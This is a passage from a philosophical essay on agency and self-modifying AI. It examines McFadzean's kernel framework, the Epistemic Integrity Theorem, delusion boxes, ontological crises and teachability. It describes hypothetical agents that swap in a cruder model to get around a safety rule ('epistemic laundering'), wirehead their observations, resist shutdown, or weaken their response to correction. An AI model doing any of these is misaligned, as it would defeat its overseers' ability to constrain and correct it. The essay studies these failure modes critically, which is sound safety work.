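By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every modification whether the kernel would survive. The notes therefore use a sound but incomplete check, which approves only changes that preserve the kernel but may reject harmless ones. A check that rejects everything is sound, but an agent that uses it never changes. The notes accept this outcome as a limit on the agent's capability, not a loss of its sovereignty. The *Axionic Agency FAQ* calls a similar outcome the "Stasis Regime", in which tighter constraints leave an agent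 intact but unable to make progress on complex goals. Rice's theorem doesn't make stasis unavoidable, because designers can limit the agent to changes that are simple enough to check or that come with a proof.

The check is also a program, and a bad replacement could approve anything. The notes include it in the *trusted computing base*, the set of components that everything else relies on. They let the agent upgrade the check only in restricted ways, such as strengthening it or proving that the new version is sound. If strengthening means adding tests, the new check can't approve anything the old one would have rejected, so the agent can only become more static. Proofs of soundness bring back the Löbian obstacle, at least when the new check relies on reasoning as powerful as the theory used to approve it.

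Since every action carries some risk to the kernel, a rule that allowed only perfectly safe actions would allow none. The notes on *I.2 — Agency as Semantic Constraint* therefore set a tolerance, ε. Let ω be the state that results from action a in state s. The *kernel risk* of the action is

r_K(a, s) = Pr[K(ω) = 0 | a, s]

and the action is admissible if this risk is at most ε. Between two admissible actions, the agent takes the one with the higher value. If either action exceeds the tolerance, it takes the one with the lower risk. For example, let ε be one in a million. An action worth 10 with a risk of four in ten million then beats an action worth 2 with a risk of one in ten million. Without this rule, the agent might give up everything else it wants for tiny gains in safety.

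But to follow the rule, the agent must assign probabilities to futures in which its kernel is gone, and sometimes rank its actions by those probabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such futures cannot be evaluated.

Small risks accumulate over many actions, just as they do over many rewrites. The *Structural Alignment I — Notes* require the tolerance to shrink towards zero over time so that the total risk stays bounded. The notes on I.2 contradict this by saying the tolerance has a physical lower limit above zero, which no increase in intelligence removes.

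### Choosing to lose control

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a robbery adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to kill the man's children one by one if he refuses. The police are about fifteen minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber will probably kill the whole family so that they can't help the police find him. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out and does best to leave. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

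*Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification* (2025), another essay on the framework, seems to forbid taking the drug. It warns that an agent that disables its own reflection, even "temporarily", risks irreversible collapse, and it requires reflection to remain part of decisions at every level. That risk is a reason to weigh the danger of taking the drug against the danger of refusing it, but it doesn't show that taking the drug is incoherent. *The Sovereign Kernel* treats sleep and anaesthesia as harmless to the kernel because the underlying architecture survives, and a drug that wears off could count as harmless for the same reason.

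The rule for kernel risk has a strange result: it lets the man take the drug to save himself but not to save his children. Suppose the drug has a 1 per cent chance of causing permanent damage, and refusing it gives him a 50 per cent chance of being killed. Both risks are far above the tolerance of one in a million, so the rule requires the lower one and he takes the drug. Now suppose the robber threatens only the children. The drug still carries a 1 per cent risk to the man and refusing it carries almost none, so the rule forbids him to take it, however much he loves them. He can't raise the tolerance to reflect the high stakes because, according to the notes on I.2, the system's design fixes it and it isn't a value judgement. Many parents would take the drug, and they would understand what they were choosing.

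Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship was out of danger. During the song he could still form wishes, but they had no effect on the ship's course. The ropes protected his considered judgement from a temptation that would have killed him. An agent can therefore have good reason to give up control temporarily to remain an agent afterwards.

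Permanent loss of agency is the harder case. A woman with an incurable illness and constant severe pain might ask her doctors to keep her unconscious until she dies, having compared the alternatives and held to her decision for months. *The Sovereign Kernel* attributes apparent cases of self-destruction, including suicide, to emotion that overrides reflection. That may be true of many people in a crisis, but extending the claim to everyone requires evidence about how people decide. The essay supports it only with the argument that reflective endorsement is impossible.

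The *Structural Alignment I — Notes*, on a paper dated five days after that essay, are more permissive than the essay. They say an agent can preserve its kernel and still coherently choose shutdown or destruction, provided it evaluates the choice within a coherent framework. They exclude only a choice that destroys the evaluator while treating that destruction as a selectable outcome. But the woman does select such an outcome, because she knowingly chooses a future in which she will never deliberate again.

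### Succession, surrender and destruction

The framework's reply is to separate three ways in which an agent can stop. The notes on *I.2 — Agency as Semantic Constraint* define them as follows:

- In *succession*, an authorised successor takes over with its kernel intact, inherits the agent's authority and keeps the same kernel constraints.
- In *surrender*, the agent halts and doesn't resist intervention. It doesn't evaluate its own destruction as an outcome.
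- *Destruction* is physical annihilation without succession or surrender, and the agent doesn't author it.

The archive program undergoes succession when version 7 hands over to version 8, surrender when it halts at its owner's command, and destruction when a fire melts its processors. The framework separates these cases because a machine that assigned a high value to being shut down might try to cause its own shutdown, and one that assigned it a very low value might resist. The framework tries to avoid both problems by making surrender part of the control system instead of an option with a value.

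Surrender still needs a trigger, because the archive program should halt when its owner tells it to but not when the burglar does. If a fixed rule checks the owner's key and stops the program, its designers have solved an engineering problem, but the program hasn't chosen anything. If the program decides for itself whether to halt, it has to compare halting with carrying on. Suppose the owner has announced that she will erase the program as soon as it stops. Halting then has a kernel risk close to 1 and fails the test for admissible actions, unless surrender is exempt from that test. An exemption would let the program halt, but it would also mean that the program can knowingly end its own agency.

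The woman who asks for permanent sedation doesn't fit any of the three descriptions well. She leaves no successor, and her doctors aren't destroying her against her will. Surrender comes closest, but it leaves out the comparison between pain and unconsciousness that led to her decision.

### Is agency inescapable?

Philosophers debated a related argument well before McFadzean's framework. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes *constitutivism* as a family of views that try to ground normativity, or what we ought to do, in standards or aims that are constitutive of action and agency. He attributes its growing popularity mostly to Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman. Korsgaard sees agency as the capacity to constitute oneself, while Velleman explains it in terms of self-understanding. If either account is right, anyone who acts is already committed to certain standards, whatever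 else she wants.

The rules of chess are also constitutive, but they bind only people who have a reason to play. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argued that the standards of agency are optional in the same way. He imagined a *shmagent*, which closely resembles an agent but lacks the aim supposedly constitutive of agency. If we tell it that it isn't really acting, it replies that it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. To show that it ought to be an agent, we would need a reason that doesn't come from the standards of agency. The archive program could similarly reply that, as long as the records survive, it doesn't matter that replacing itself with metal plates and a door lock would end its sovereign agency.

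In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) replied that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency has the largest jurisdiction, since both playing chess and giving it up are exercises of agency. Second, agency is closed under reflection. A chess player can step outside the game to ask whether she should play, but anyone who asks whether she should be an agent is asking for reasons, which is something agents do. A shmagent that really argues with us is therefore already an agent, and one that only makes the right sounds poses no challenge.

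Enoch considers someone who can't leave the game of agency but plays it under protest. Ferrero answers that a person can play chess this way because she can go through the motions for another purpose, such as staying alive when a gunman orders her to play. But pretending is itself intentional, so nobody can pretend to be an agent without being one.

An agent can still choose to end its own agency. Ferrero says explicitly that people can do this deliberately, for a while or permanently, and that they can make themselves temporarily irrational. Someone deciding whether to do so weighs reasons by the standards of agency, and she has to remain an agent long enough to carry out her decision. Her loss of agency is then the culmination of her exercising it. The constitutive argument is right about her while she deliberates, but it doesn't limit what she can decide.

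Ferrero also warns that closure under reflection doesn't guarantee stability under reflection. The standards of agency apply to the question of whether to remain an agent, but an agent who applies them correctly may conclude that it should not. His closure concerns the standpoint from which agents deliberate, whereas reflective closure concerns which new standards an agent accepts.

Constitutivism doesn't require agency to be permanent, or even worth having. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves are legal even when nobody has a reason to play.

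Whether an agent can give up its agency matters much more when someone is relying on the standards of agency to keep a machine safe. Suppose the archive program replaces its evaluator with the fixed table of responses. The standards of agency no longer apply to it, but the table can still release files and erase disks. Ferrero can set such a system aside because it doesn't take part in the argument about normativity, but its owner still has to deal with what it does.

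### What has to stay fixed during a change

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues that the part of a system that makes a change must itself stay unmodified, at least during the change. For example, the routine that installs version 8 of the archive program has to keep working until the installation is complete. Perrier calls this fixed part a *supplement*, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Perrier's claim is weaker than the Reflective Stability Theorem and much easier to defend.

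Every change to a program needs some part to stay fixed while it happens, but that part can itself be changed later. Suppose the program consists of two modules. On Monday the first rewrites the second, and on Tuesday the new second module rewrites the first. One module stays fixed during each change, yet by Tuesday night none of the original code is left. Similarly, Koch's point that a criterion must stay fixed during one judgement doesn't show that the same criterion must stay fixed through every judgement.

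Perrier uses algebra to describe how updates can affect the tests a system uses to recognise itself. Let the operator U update the system's state, D test for a feature, and R produce the system's description of itself. The *commutator* [U, D] = UD − DU is zero if testing and updating give the same result in either order. Suppose the archive program uses standard A or standard B, updating swaps the two, and only states with standard A pass the test. If the program starts with A, it passes when tested before the update but fails when tested afterwards, because it then uses B. The commutator is therefore not zero.

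If the self-description R is built from such tests, Perrier proves that

[U, R] = Σ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ

where the operators Aⱼ and Bⱼ depend on how R uses the tests. Unless the terms happen to vanish or cancel, the self-description is affected too. Updating a description that the system made earlier then generally gives a different result from describing the system after the update.

In this algebra, a candidate for the system's lasting identity is a *projector*, an operator that picks out the states with a certain property. The identity is unconditional if the projector commutes with U, D and R. Perrier shows that it must then also commute with [U, D], a further condition that most candidates fail. Perrier also says in places that no unconditional identity exists once updates reach the tests, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the archive program had a third state, a read-only mode, which the update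 leaves alone and the test rejects. The update and the test still wouldn't commute, but both would preserve the division between read-only and writable states, and so would a self-description that only reports the test. The algebra shows that a permanent invariant isn't guaranteed, although a particular system may have one.

Designers can create such an invariant by putting the part that judges changes where no update can alter it. Perrier notes that the system then depends on something outside its own modifications and isn't fully self-directed. McFadzean's framework does much the same by placing the kernel check in the trusted computing base and restricting how the agent may upgrade it. The archive program will keep its kernel only as long as the check is sound and nothing bypasses it, which depends on the hardware, the operating system and the people who maintain them.

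## Must a reflectively closed agent protect its own ability to know?

The rule for kernel risk allows an action only if the agent's estimate of the risk is low enough. An agent can meet such a limit by choosing a safer action or by adopting a worse model that gives the same action a lower estimate.

Suppose the archive program may release a document only if it estimates the risk of a leak at 1 per cent or less. Someone requests a release worth 4 points. The program's best model correctly estimates the risk at 3 per cent, so the rule forbids the release, but an older, cruder model estimates it at 0.5 per cent. If the program switches to the older model, the rule allows the release, although the real risk is still 3 per cent.

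The switch raises expected utility even by the program's present beliefs. A leak subtracts 50 points, so the release is worth 4 − 0.03 × 50 = 2.5 points on average, while refusing it is worth 0. If the program accepts any rewrite that raises expected utility, and the leak rule covers only releases, it accepts the switch. The program then satisfies reflective closure even though it has given up some of its ability to know in order to get past its own rule.

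Third-party notes on McFadzean's *Epistemic Integrity Theorem (EIT)* call this *epistemic laundering*. It is possible because the agent's predictions come from parts of the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the obstacles to good reasoning by agents that exist within the world they reason about. It describes these agents as made of parts that they can modify and that can work against each other.

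### What makes one model better than another?

The squared penalty used earlier for the owner's approvals is the *Brier score*. If an event has a true chance p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second comes from the forecaster's error. For an event that happens 90 per cent of the time, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.09. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.09 + 0.3² = 0.18, so moving from 0.6 to 0.9 is an epistemic improvement.

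Some plausible penalties reward dishonest forecasts. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an agent that believed an event was 90% likely would expect a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 0.9 but only 0.10 for claiming certainty.

Many rules are proper, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes attempts to narrow them down. Some philosophers propose conditions that only the Brier score meets, while others propose conditions that allow a whole family of proper rules. The choice matters because proper rules can rank two imperfect models differently. If a leak has a 10 per cent chance, and one model forecasts 0 while another forecasts 0.25, their expected Brier penalties are 0.10 and 0.1125. The model that treats the leak as impossible therefore scores better. Under the *logarithmic*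 rule, the penalty is −ln r, where r is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The penalty for the forecast of 0 is infinite if a leak occurs, so the other model scores better in expectation.

### Why an agent would want better beliefs

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent maximising expected utility should never prefer to ignore free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as forerunners of the result.

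Suppose the archive program has an unlabelled disk that is equally likely to hold records worth 10 points or to be blank. Another archive offers 6 points for the disk, whatever is on it. If the program can't read the disk first, it sells, because keeping the disk is worth only 5 points on average. If it can read the disk first without losing any points, it keeps a full disk and sells a blank one, so its expected payoff is ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 points.

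The proof compares choosing after the evidence with choosing before it. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the possible results, and A₁, A₂ and so on the available acts:

Σₖ P(eₖ) maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(eₖ) EU(Aⱼ | eₖ)

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right it picks one act for all of them. After any result it can still take the act it would have picked in advance, so the left side can't be smaller. The left side is larger if some possible result would make a different act strictly better.

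Poor evidence does no harm, but it may not help. If the disk has a label that is right 80 per cent of the time, a disk marked "full" is worth 8 and one marked "blank" is worth 2. The program keeps a disk marked "full" and sells one marked "blank" for 6, for an average of 7. If the label is right only 55 per cent of the time, even a disk marked "full" is worth only 5.5, so the program sells either way and gets 6. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's argument to cases where the agent is uncertain what it has observed.

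The inequality also gives an agent a reason to keep the knowledge it has. A program that can get 8 with its present model won't choose to go back to one that gets it 6. This holds for almost any goals, since even a murderer does better with accurate beliefs.

The archive program gained by switching to the cruder leak model because the leak rule forbids the release if the program knows the risk. Good's proof doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the same acts remain available whatever the agent learns. The designers can remove this incentive without a general theory of knowledge by extending the rule to rewrites, so that the program rejects any change that would lead to releases whose leak risk is above 1 per cent according to its *present* model.

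### When free evidence does harm

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". The proof assumes that the list of acts is fixed and that learning does not alter the payoffs or the chances of the states. It also assumes that the agent has definite probabilities and expects to update them correctly, a form of self-trust that logical inductors only approach over time.

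Other agents' reactions can break the first condition. Suppose the other archive can tell whether the program has read the disk, and withdraws its offer if it has, because it expects the program to sell only blanks. After reading the disk, the program is left with something worth 5 on average that it could have sold unread for 6. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the standard reply that such cases involve a hidden cost of learning. This reply keeps the theorem true, but an agent whose beliefs others can read must then account for their reactions before it can call any evidence free.

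Beliefs can also change the outcome directly. Suppose a climber's only way down is to jump a gap. She succeeds 80 per cent of the time if she is confident and 50 per cent if she has just read the accident statistics. Since she has to jump either way, reading the statistics can't improve her choice, and it lowers her chance of success.

*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under several plausible decision theories, the theorem fails in a different way for agents with *imprecise* probabilities. These agents give a claim a range of probabilities instead of one. Suppose such an agent can take 4 points or bet on a fair coin that pays 10 for heads, so the bet has an expected value of 5. The agent then learns whether "the coin landed heads" has the same truth value as some claim X, which for all it knows could have any probability from 0 to 1. If the two match, the coin landed heads exactly when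 X is true, so heads may now have any probability as well. The same is true if they differ. An agent that judges each act by its lowest expected value will therefore take the 4 points whatever it learns, although it preferred the bet at the start.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow instead advise making your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is rational only as a way of doing that. This explains all three cases, because the program keeps the disk whatever it reads, the climber jumps whatever the statistics are, and the cautious agent takes the 4 points either way.

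An agent might also value accuracy for its own sake. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) treats this separately from the practical value of evidence. Reading the disk cuts the program's expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0, even if nobody wants to buy or keep the disk. But an agent that cares about its score has an easier way to improve it than reading the disk.

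### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a *delusion box*, a device that stands between an agent and the world and that the agent can program to replace its observations. They asked what four idealised agents would do with one:

- A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward signal, sets the signal to its maximum.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by what it observes, feeds itself observations that satisfy the goal.
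- A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each input it predicts correctly, feeds itself a predictable sequence.
- A knowledge-seeking agent, which wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, avoids constant use of the box, because the box's output would teach it nothing about the world beyond.

The reinforcement learner doesn't need to be sure that the box exists to use it. Let P be the probability that it exists, and r the average reward without it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P, while not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). Using it is therefore better if P is above 1/(2 − r), so an agent that earns 0.5 on average without the box will use it if it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau describe their results as statements supported by arguments, not as theorems.

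The prediction-seeking agent is the most relevant case for an agent that protects its knowledge. A proper scoring rule gives a prediction-seeking agent no reason to misreport its forecasts, but the agent can still choose what to forecast. For example, the archive program could get a perfect score by disconnecting its sensors and predicting that it will receive no input.

As with self-fulfilling forecasts, designers could train a separate predictor without rewarding it for steering events. But the rest of the agent might still seek out observations that are easy to predict or corrupt the predictor's output, so designers would also need to protect the predictor from the rest of the agent.

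Self-protection can also prevent an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau consider a *survival agent*, whose only goal is to keep its original code, in a world that deletes the code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it never finds out if the world later changes. Similarly, if reading a damaged disk once crashed the evaluator of an archive program that puts its kernel first, the program might avoid that disk forever, even after a technician had repaired it.

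### The Epistemic Integrity Theorem

McFadzean's framework has a general answer to epistemic laundering. According to the third-party notes, a reflectively closed agent can't coherently endorse a self-modification that makes its predictions materially worse at the current stakes. In the notation of the notes, M(s′) is the model the agent would have after the change, and the change must satisfy

Score_s(Lift(M(s′))) ≥ BestScore(s) − κ(Stakes(s))

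BestScore(s) is the best score available to the agent now, under a strictly proper scoring rule that ignores speed, cost and usefulness. Under *capability closure*, "available" covers every model the agent could easily build, retrieve or reconstruct. The archive program therefore can't move its accurate leak model to a backup disk and claim that the cruder one is the best it has.

The tolerance κ shrinks as the stakes rise. For example, if a model's score is the negative of its Brier penalty, the best available model might score −0.09 and a proposed one −0.12. The proposed model would pass with a tolerance of 0.05, which might suit forecasts of tomorrow's network traffic, but fail with a tolerance of 0.01, which might suit forecasts of leaks.

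*Lift* translates the new model into predictions that the agent can compare with its current ones, because the two models may use different vocabularies. If no translation exists, the agent can't endorse the change. For example, it can't endorse a model that explains every leak by "bad fortune" and predicts nothing about when leaks will happen.

The deduction from these definitions is valid but short. The notes first give a rule that if a reflectively closed agent endorses a change, the change is epistemically admissible. They then state the inequality as a theorem, but it only spells out what "admissible" means. The framework stipulates the scoring rule, the tolerance, capability closure and the translation requirement. The notes don't derive the rule that connects these to reflective closure, and the rule doesn't follow from the definition of closure as binding endorsement together with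 the capacity to select again. For example, a program with a mediocre model of network traffic can still bind itself to a successor. Nonetheless, the *Axionic Agency FAQ* lists epistemic integrity among commitments it calls "mathematical necessities".

The notes argue that without the rule, "any constraint evaluated under a manipulable epistemic lens becomes advisory". This is a good reason to protect the knowledge a constraint depends on, as the leak example shows, but not to keep every prediction close to the best available. An examiner who removes the names from exam papers predicts the marks less well but grades more fairly. Similarly, the archive program's owner might ask it to delete its detailed model of her habits, and a program that cares about her privacy could agree. If predicting her counts as high-stakes, the inequality would forbid the deletion.

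The inequality also fails to block some of the changes that worry McFadzean. If a leak has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a model that treats it as impossible has an expected Brier penalty only one millionth higher, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept the model. The logarithmic rule would penalise it without limit, but the notes require only that the rule be strictly proper. Another weakness is that the agent has to estimate the stakes. A model that underestimates the harm from leaks lowers this estimate and so raises its own tolerance, unless the agent makes the estimate with the best model available before the change.

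Small losses can also add up. The program could adopt a model that is 0.01 worse, then delete the better one and the data needed to rebuild it. The best available score is now lower, and the next change can lower it again. The notes list the deletion of good models as something the theorem blocks, but the inequality applies to the model the successor uses, not to the models it could still recover.

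By the notes' own account, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has any good model or sound evidence. The delusion box corrupts that evidence, and an agent that used it could show an improving score throughout. These gaps also affect a later result in the series, the *Responsibility Attribution Theorem (RAT)*. According to third-party notes, RAT holds that a reflectively closed agent can't coherently endorse major, avoidable indirect harm, and relies on epistemic integrity to stop the agent from using a model that omits the harm.

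An agent therefore has a strong practical reason to protect its ability to know wherever its decisions depend on that ability, but none of this makes ignorance incoherent.

### When the better model leaves something out

Good's theorem covers answers to questions that the agent can already ask, but a new model may change the questions. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The new model predicts better, but the goal now refers to things that the model may not contain. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model uses.

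An agent can avoid the crisis by defining its goals over its own observations, which remain after any change to its model. But the agents that use the delusion box also define their goals this way. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* instead recommends defining the utility function over the agent's model of the world, and notes that this requires an accurate model. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. So a designer who uses this approach to avoid the delusion box has to specify what happens to the agent's goals when its model changes.

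De Blanc proposes translating the new model's states into the old model's. If U gives values to the old states, and φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, then U applied after φ gives values to the new states. To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models simulate each other as closely as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and both models should predict similar observations. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair with the smallest total.

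His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five squares. The best translation found in ten runs from random starting points matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second and the new fourth with the old third. It split the middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end keeps a value of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

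Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second square, the same translation would give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The structure of the corridor doesn't determine whether the middle square half satisfies the goal. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, limited to models with finitely many states, and too slow for large ones.

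The Lift in the Epistemic Integrity Theorem doesn't help with this, because it carries over predictions, not values. The quantum model can predict every thermometer reading and pass the test, but the agent may still not know what it is supposed to keep warm.

When a better model replaces a concept that an agent's goals depend on, sometimes the right response is to find what plays the same role in the new model. The concept of temperature survived a change in physics because hot rooms still differ from cold ones under the new theory. But if a magistrate whose duty is to punish witches learns that there are none, the magistrate shouldn't punish whoever most resembles one.

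The archive program faces this choice if its new model predicts keystrokes and door-card readings but has no variable for "owner", while its rule still requires it to release documents only on the owner's instruction. The third-party notes on *Agenthood as a Fixed Point (AFP)* warn of a system that concludes, "Humans are not agents; they are heuristic subroutines." Such a system has assumed that "agent" is a concept to discard, like "witch", rather than one to redefine in the new model's terms, like "temperature", and it can't determine from its prediction score whether that assumption is right.

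### When correction stops having an effect

If the program has misread its rule, the owner could correct it, as long as it can still learn from her. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying system can lose this ability while its performance stays high. They call a system *teachable* if, after any self-modifications it is allowed to make, it can still use new information from humans, including corrections and changed goals, to update its beliefs and decisions.

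A system can lose its ability to learn from correction without being hostile to the people correcting it. It may drop a concept that adds nothing to its score. For example, an archive program that no longer represents consent can treat an owner's complaint about a release as an exception for that one document. The system may also change how strongly it responds to feedback. Three corrections that each remove half of the remaining error leave an eighth of it, but if the system changes itself so that each removes only 1 per cent, about 97 per cent is left, even though the update routine still runs every time. Or the system may change the part that approves rewrites so that it rejects any edit that would restore the lost sensitivity.

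The Epistemic Integrity Theorem could miss all of these changes because its inequality measures how well the successor's model predicts. A program may still predict very well after losing the ability to revise its predictions.

Wang and colleagues support the argument with a small experiment on synthetic data, which they call a toy study. They trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and another to more than twice that limit. Accuracy hardly differed, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. They then gave both the same corrective training, and accuracy on held-out correction data rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. The reported uncertainties, of 0.39 and 0.33 points, are much larger than the difference between these gains. Neither classifier modified itself, so the experiment at most illustrates how a system could remain as competent while becoming less responsive to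 correction.

One proposal is that a system accept a rewrite only if it preserves both performance and teachability. The system must not be able to loosen the teachability test, so the test could either be placed outside the system or also apply to changes to the test itself. The second option is reflective closure, with teachability as the standard.

Good's theorem gives an agent a reason to welcome new facts but not new goals. If the agent's fixed goal is to do what its owner wants, the theorem also gives it a reason to welcome the owner's corrections, because they are evidence about what the owner wants.

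But the theorem only guarantees that evidence does no harm. Once the program is sure what she wants, further corrections are worth nothing to it, and it could shut the channel to save electricity. Wang and colleagues would prevent this by making uncertainty about human goals a permanent feature that the system can't modify. This protects the channel but makes the program's forecasts less accurate. If the evidence supports 99.9 per cent confidence about one of her wishes and the design caps confidence at 90 per cent, the cap adds about 0.01 to the expected Brier penalty of each such forecast. Removing the cap would therefore improve the program's accuracy by its own scoring rule.

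## Does a better predictor see fewer agents?

The archive program's new model predicts its owner's behavior from keystrokes and door-card readings, without a variable for what she wants. As models like this improve, an observer needs to ascribe beliefs and goals to fewer things to predict them. On one view of agency, there are then fewer agents for that observer, even if everything it observes behaves as before.

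### Thermostats, traders and Martians

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict a system. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's material, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, we assume that the system will work as its designer intended. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, as long as it is working properly. From the *intentional stance*, we ascribe to the system the beliefs and goals that a rational agent in its position ought to have. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen make sense for someone who wants to win, so her opponent can rule out most of them without knowing anything about her brain.

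Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it really does have beliefs. He argues that this standard doesn't admit everything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put, so ascribing beliefs to it gives us no new predictive power.

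The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this reply could also apply to people. Suppose Martians arrive who are so intelligent that they understand us as engineers understand thermostats. They track the particles on Wall Street and predict, days ahead, what ink marks will appear on the tape that reports closing share prices, without ascribing beliefs or desires to any trader. If the lectern has no beliefs because ascribing them adds no predictive power, then traders seem to have none either from the Martians' point of view.

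Dennett rejected that conclusion because he thought the Martians would be missing patterns that really exist. Others accept something close to it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) holds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only about how well a given observer can model it as one. In a comment summarising the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that a system is an agent relative to an observer if the observer's most predictive model of the system gives it goals and beliefs. On this view, humans may not be agents relative to the Martians.

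People still experience themselves as agents, which seems hard to explain if agency depends on an outside observer. jbkjr answers that one part of a mind can take the intentional stance towards the other parts. Shah adds that a system usually can't model itself in full detail, so it makes sense for the system to model itself approximately, as something with goals and beliefs. On this account, the archive program could stop modelling anything else as an agent and still model itself as one.

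### Vingean agency

In 2022 Abram Demski, a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, described a kind of agency that depends on the observer being the weaker thinker. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more. He can't predict what she will do, but he expects it to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. If they play chess, he can predict that she will win even though he can't predict her moves.

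Bob understands Alice almost entirely through her goals. He hardly needs a separate model of her beliefs, because he doesn't think she is wrong about anything. If he knows she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he concludes there is probably cheese on the left. Demski calls this *Vingean agency*, after the same novelist as the Vingean Principle.

Suppose Bob learns more than Alice knows and can calculate further ahead. He knows that someone has moved the cheese to the right, and he predicts that she will turn left anyway. Her Vingean agency has started to disappear, since he no longer expects her to do at least as well as he could. He may still take the intentional stance, because he predicts her mistake from her false belief. But if he can eventually use the state of her nerves and muscles to calculate every step she takes, he won't need her beliefs or goals to predict her, even though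 she may have stayed the same throughout.

This matters for decision theory because some of its best-known results start from Bob's final position. A *representation theorem* takes as given all of an agent's choices, including ones it will never face, and shows that if they are consistent enough, they can be described as maximising expected utility. Demski points out that someone who knows all these choices in advance has nothing left to predict, so Vingean agency is already absent.

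He also suggests that Vingean agency might be all there is to agency, if being an agent just means having Vingean agency from *some* perspective. Ants have very little of it for someone who knows how they find the food in a kitchen. But the same person can ignore the mechanism and assume that ants find food, which is quicker and usually accurate enough, and from that simpler perspective the ants are agents again.

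The difficulty is deciding which perspectives count. Someone who knew nothing about gravity might see a river as a traveller that always finds a way to the sea. If that perspective counts, rivers are agents too. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) considers choosing perspectives by their predictive or explanatory power, but concludes that it is unclear which rules for choosing them are defensible.

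*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on LessWrong, makes the simpler claim that in many cases agency is just the observer's inability to explain and predict. A user whose computer misbehaves may feel that it has a hostile mind, while the programmer sees a bug. Commenters objected that rolling dice are unpredictable but don't look like agents, though the post had tried to exclude such cases by distinguishing known odds from a complete failure to predict. One commenter had written a simulated robot that hunts for food, and thought it had a limited kind of agency despite knowing exactly how it worked. Vingean agency deals better with the dice, because dice don't reliably achieve anything we could call a goal. It doesn't help with the robot, because the programmer can predict it completely.

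Audere's *Relative Abstracted Agency* fills in the steps between predicting someone by goals alone and predicting them by mechanism alone. It names five strategies:

- *Terminalizing* predicts outcomes from the target's goals. An amateur predicts that Magnus Carlsen will win a game of chess without knowing how.
- *Projecting* asks what the observer would do with the target's goals and resources.
- *Psychologizing* adds the target's particular strengths and weaknesses. Garry Kasparov offered pieces to the chess computer Deep Blue to steer it towards the kind of position he thought it played badly.
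- *Mechanizing* treats the target as a process, as people do when they predict jellyfish.
- *Simulating* reproduces the target in detail.

An observer can usually best predict a target much cleverer than itself from the target's goals, and a much simpler one from its mechanism or by simulating it. Audere proposes measuring where a target falls in this range by the ratio TERM/SIM, which is the target's agency relative to that observer. TERM is how much the observer would gain from the answer to one yes-or-no question about the target's goals, and SIM is how much it would gain from the answer to one about the target's physical state.

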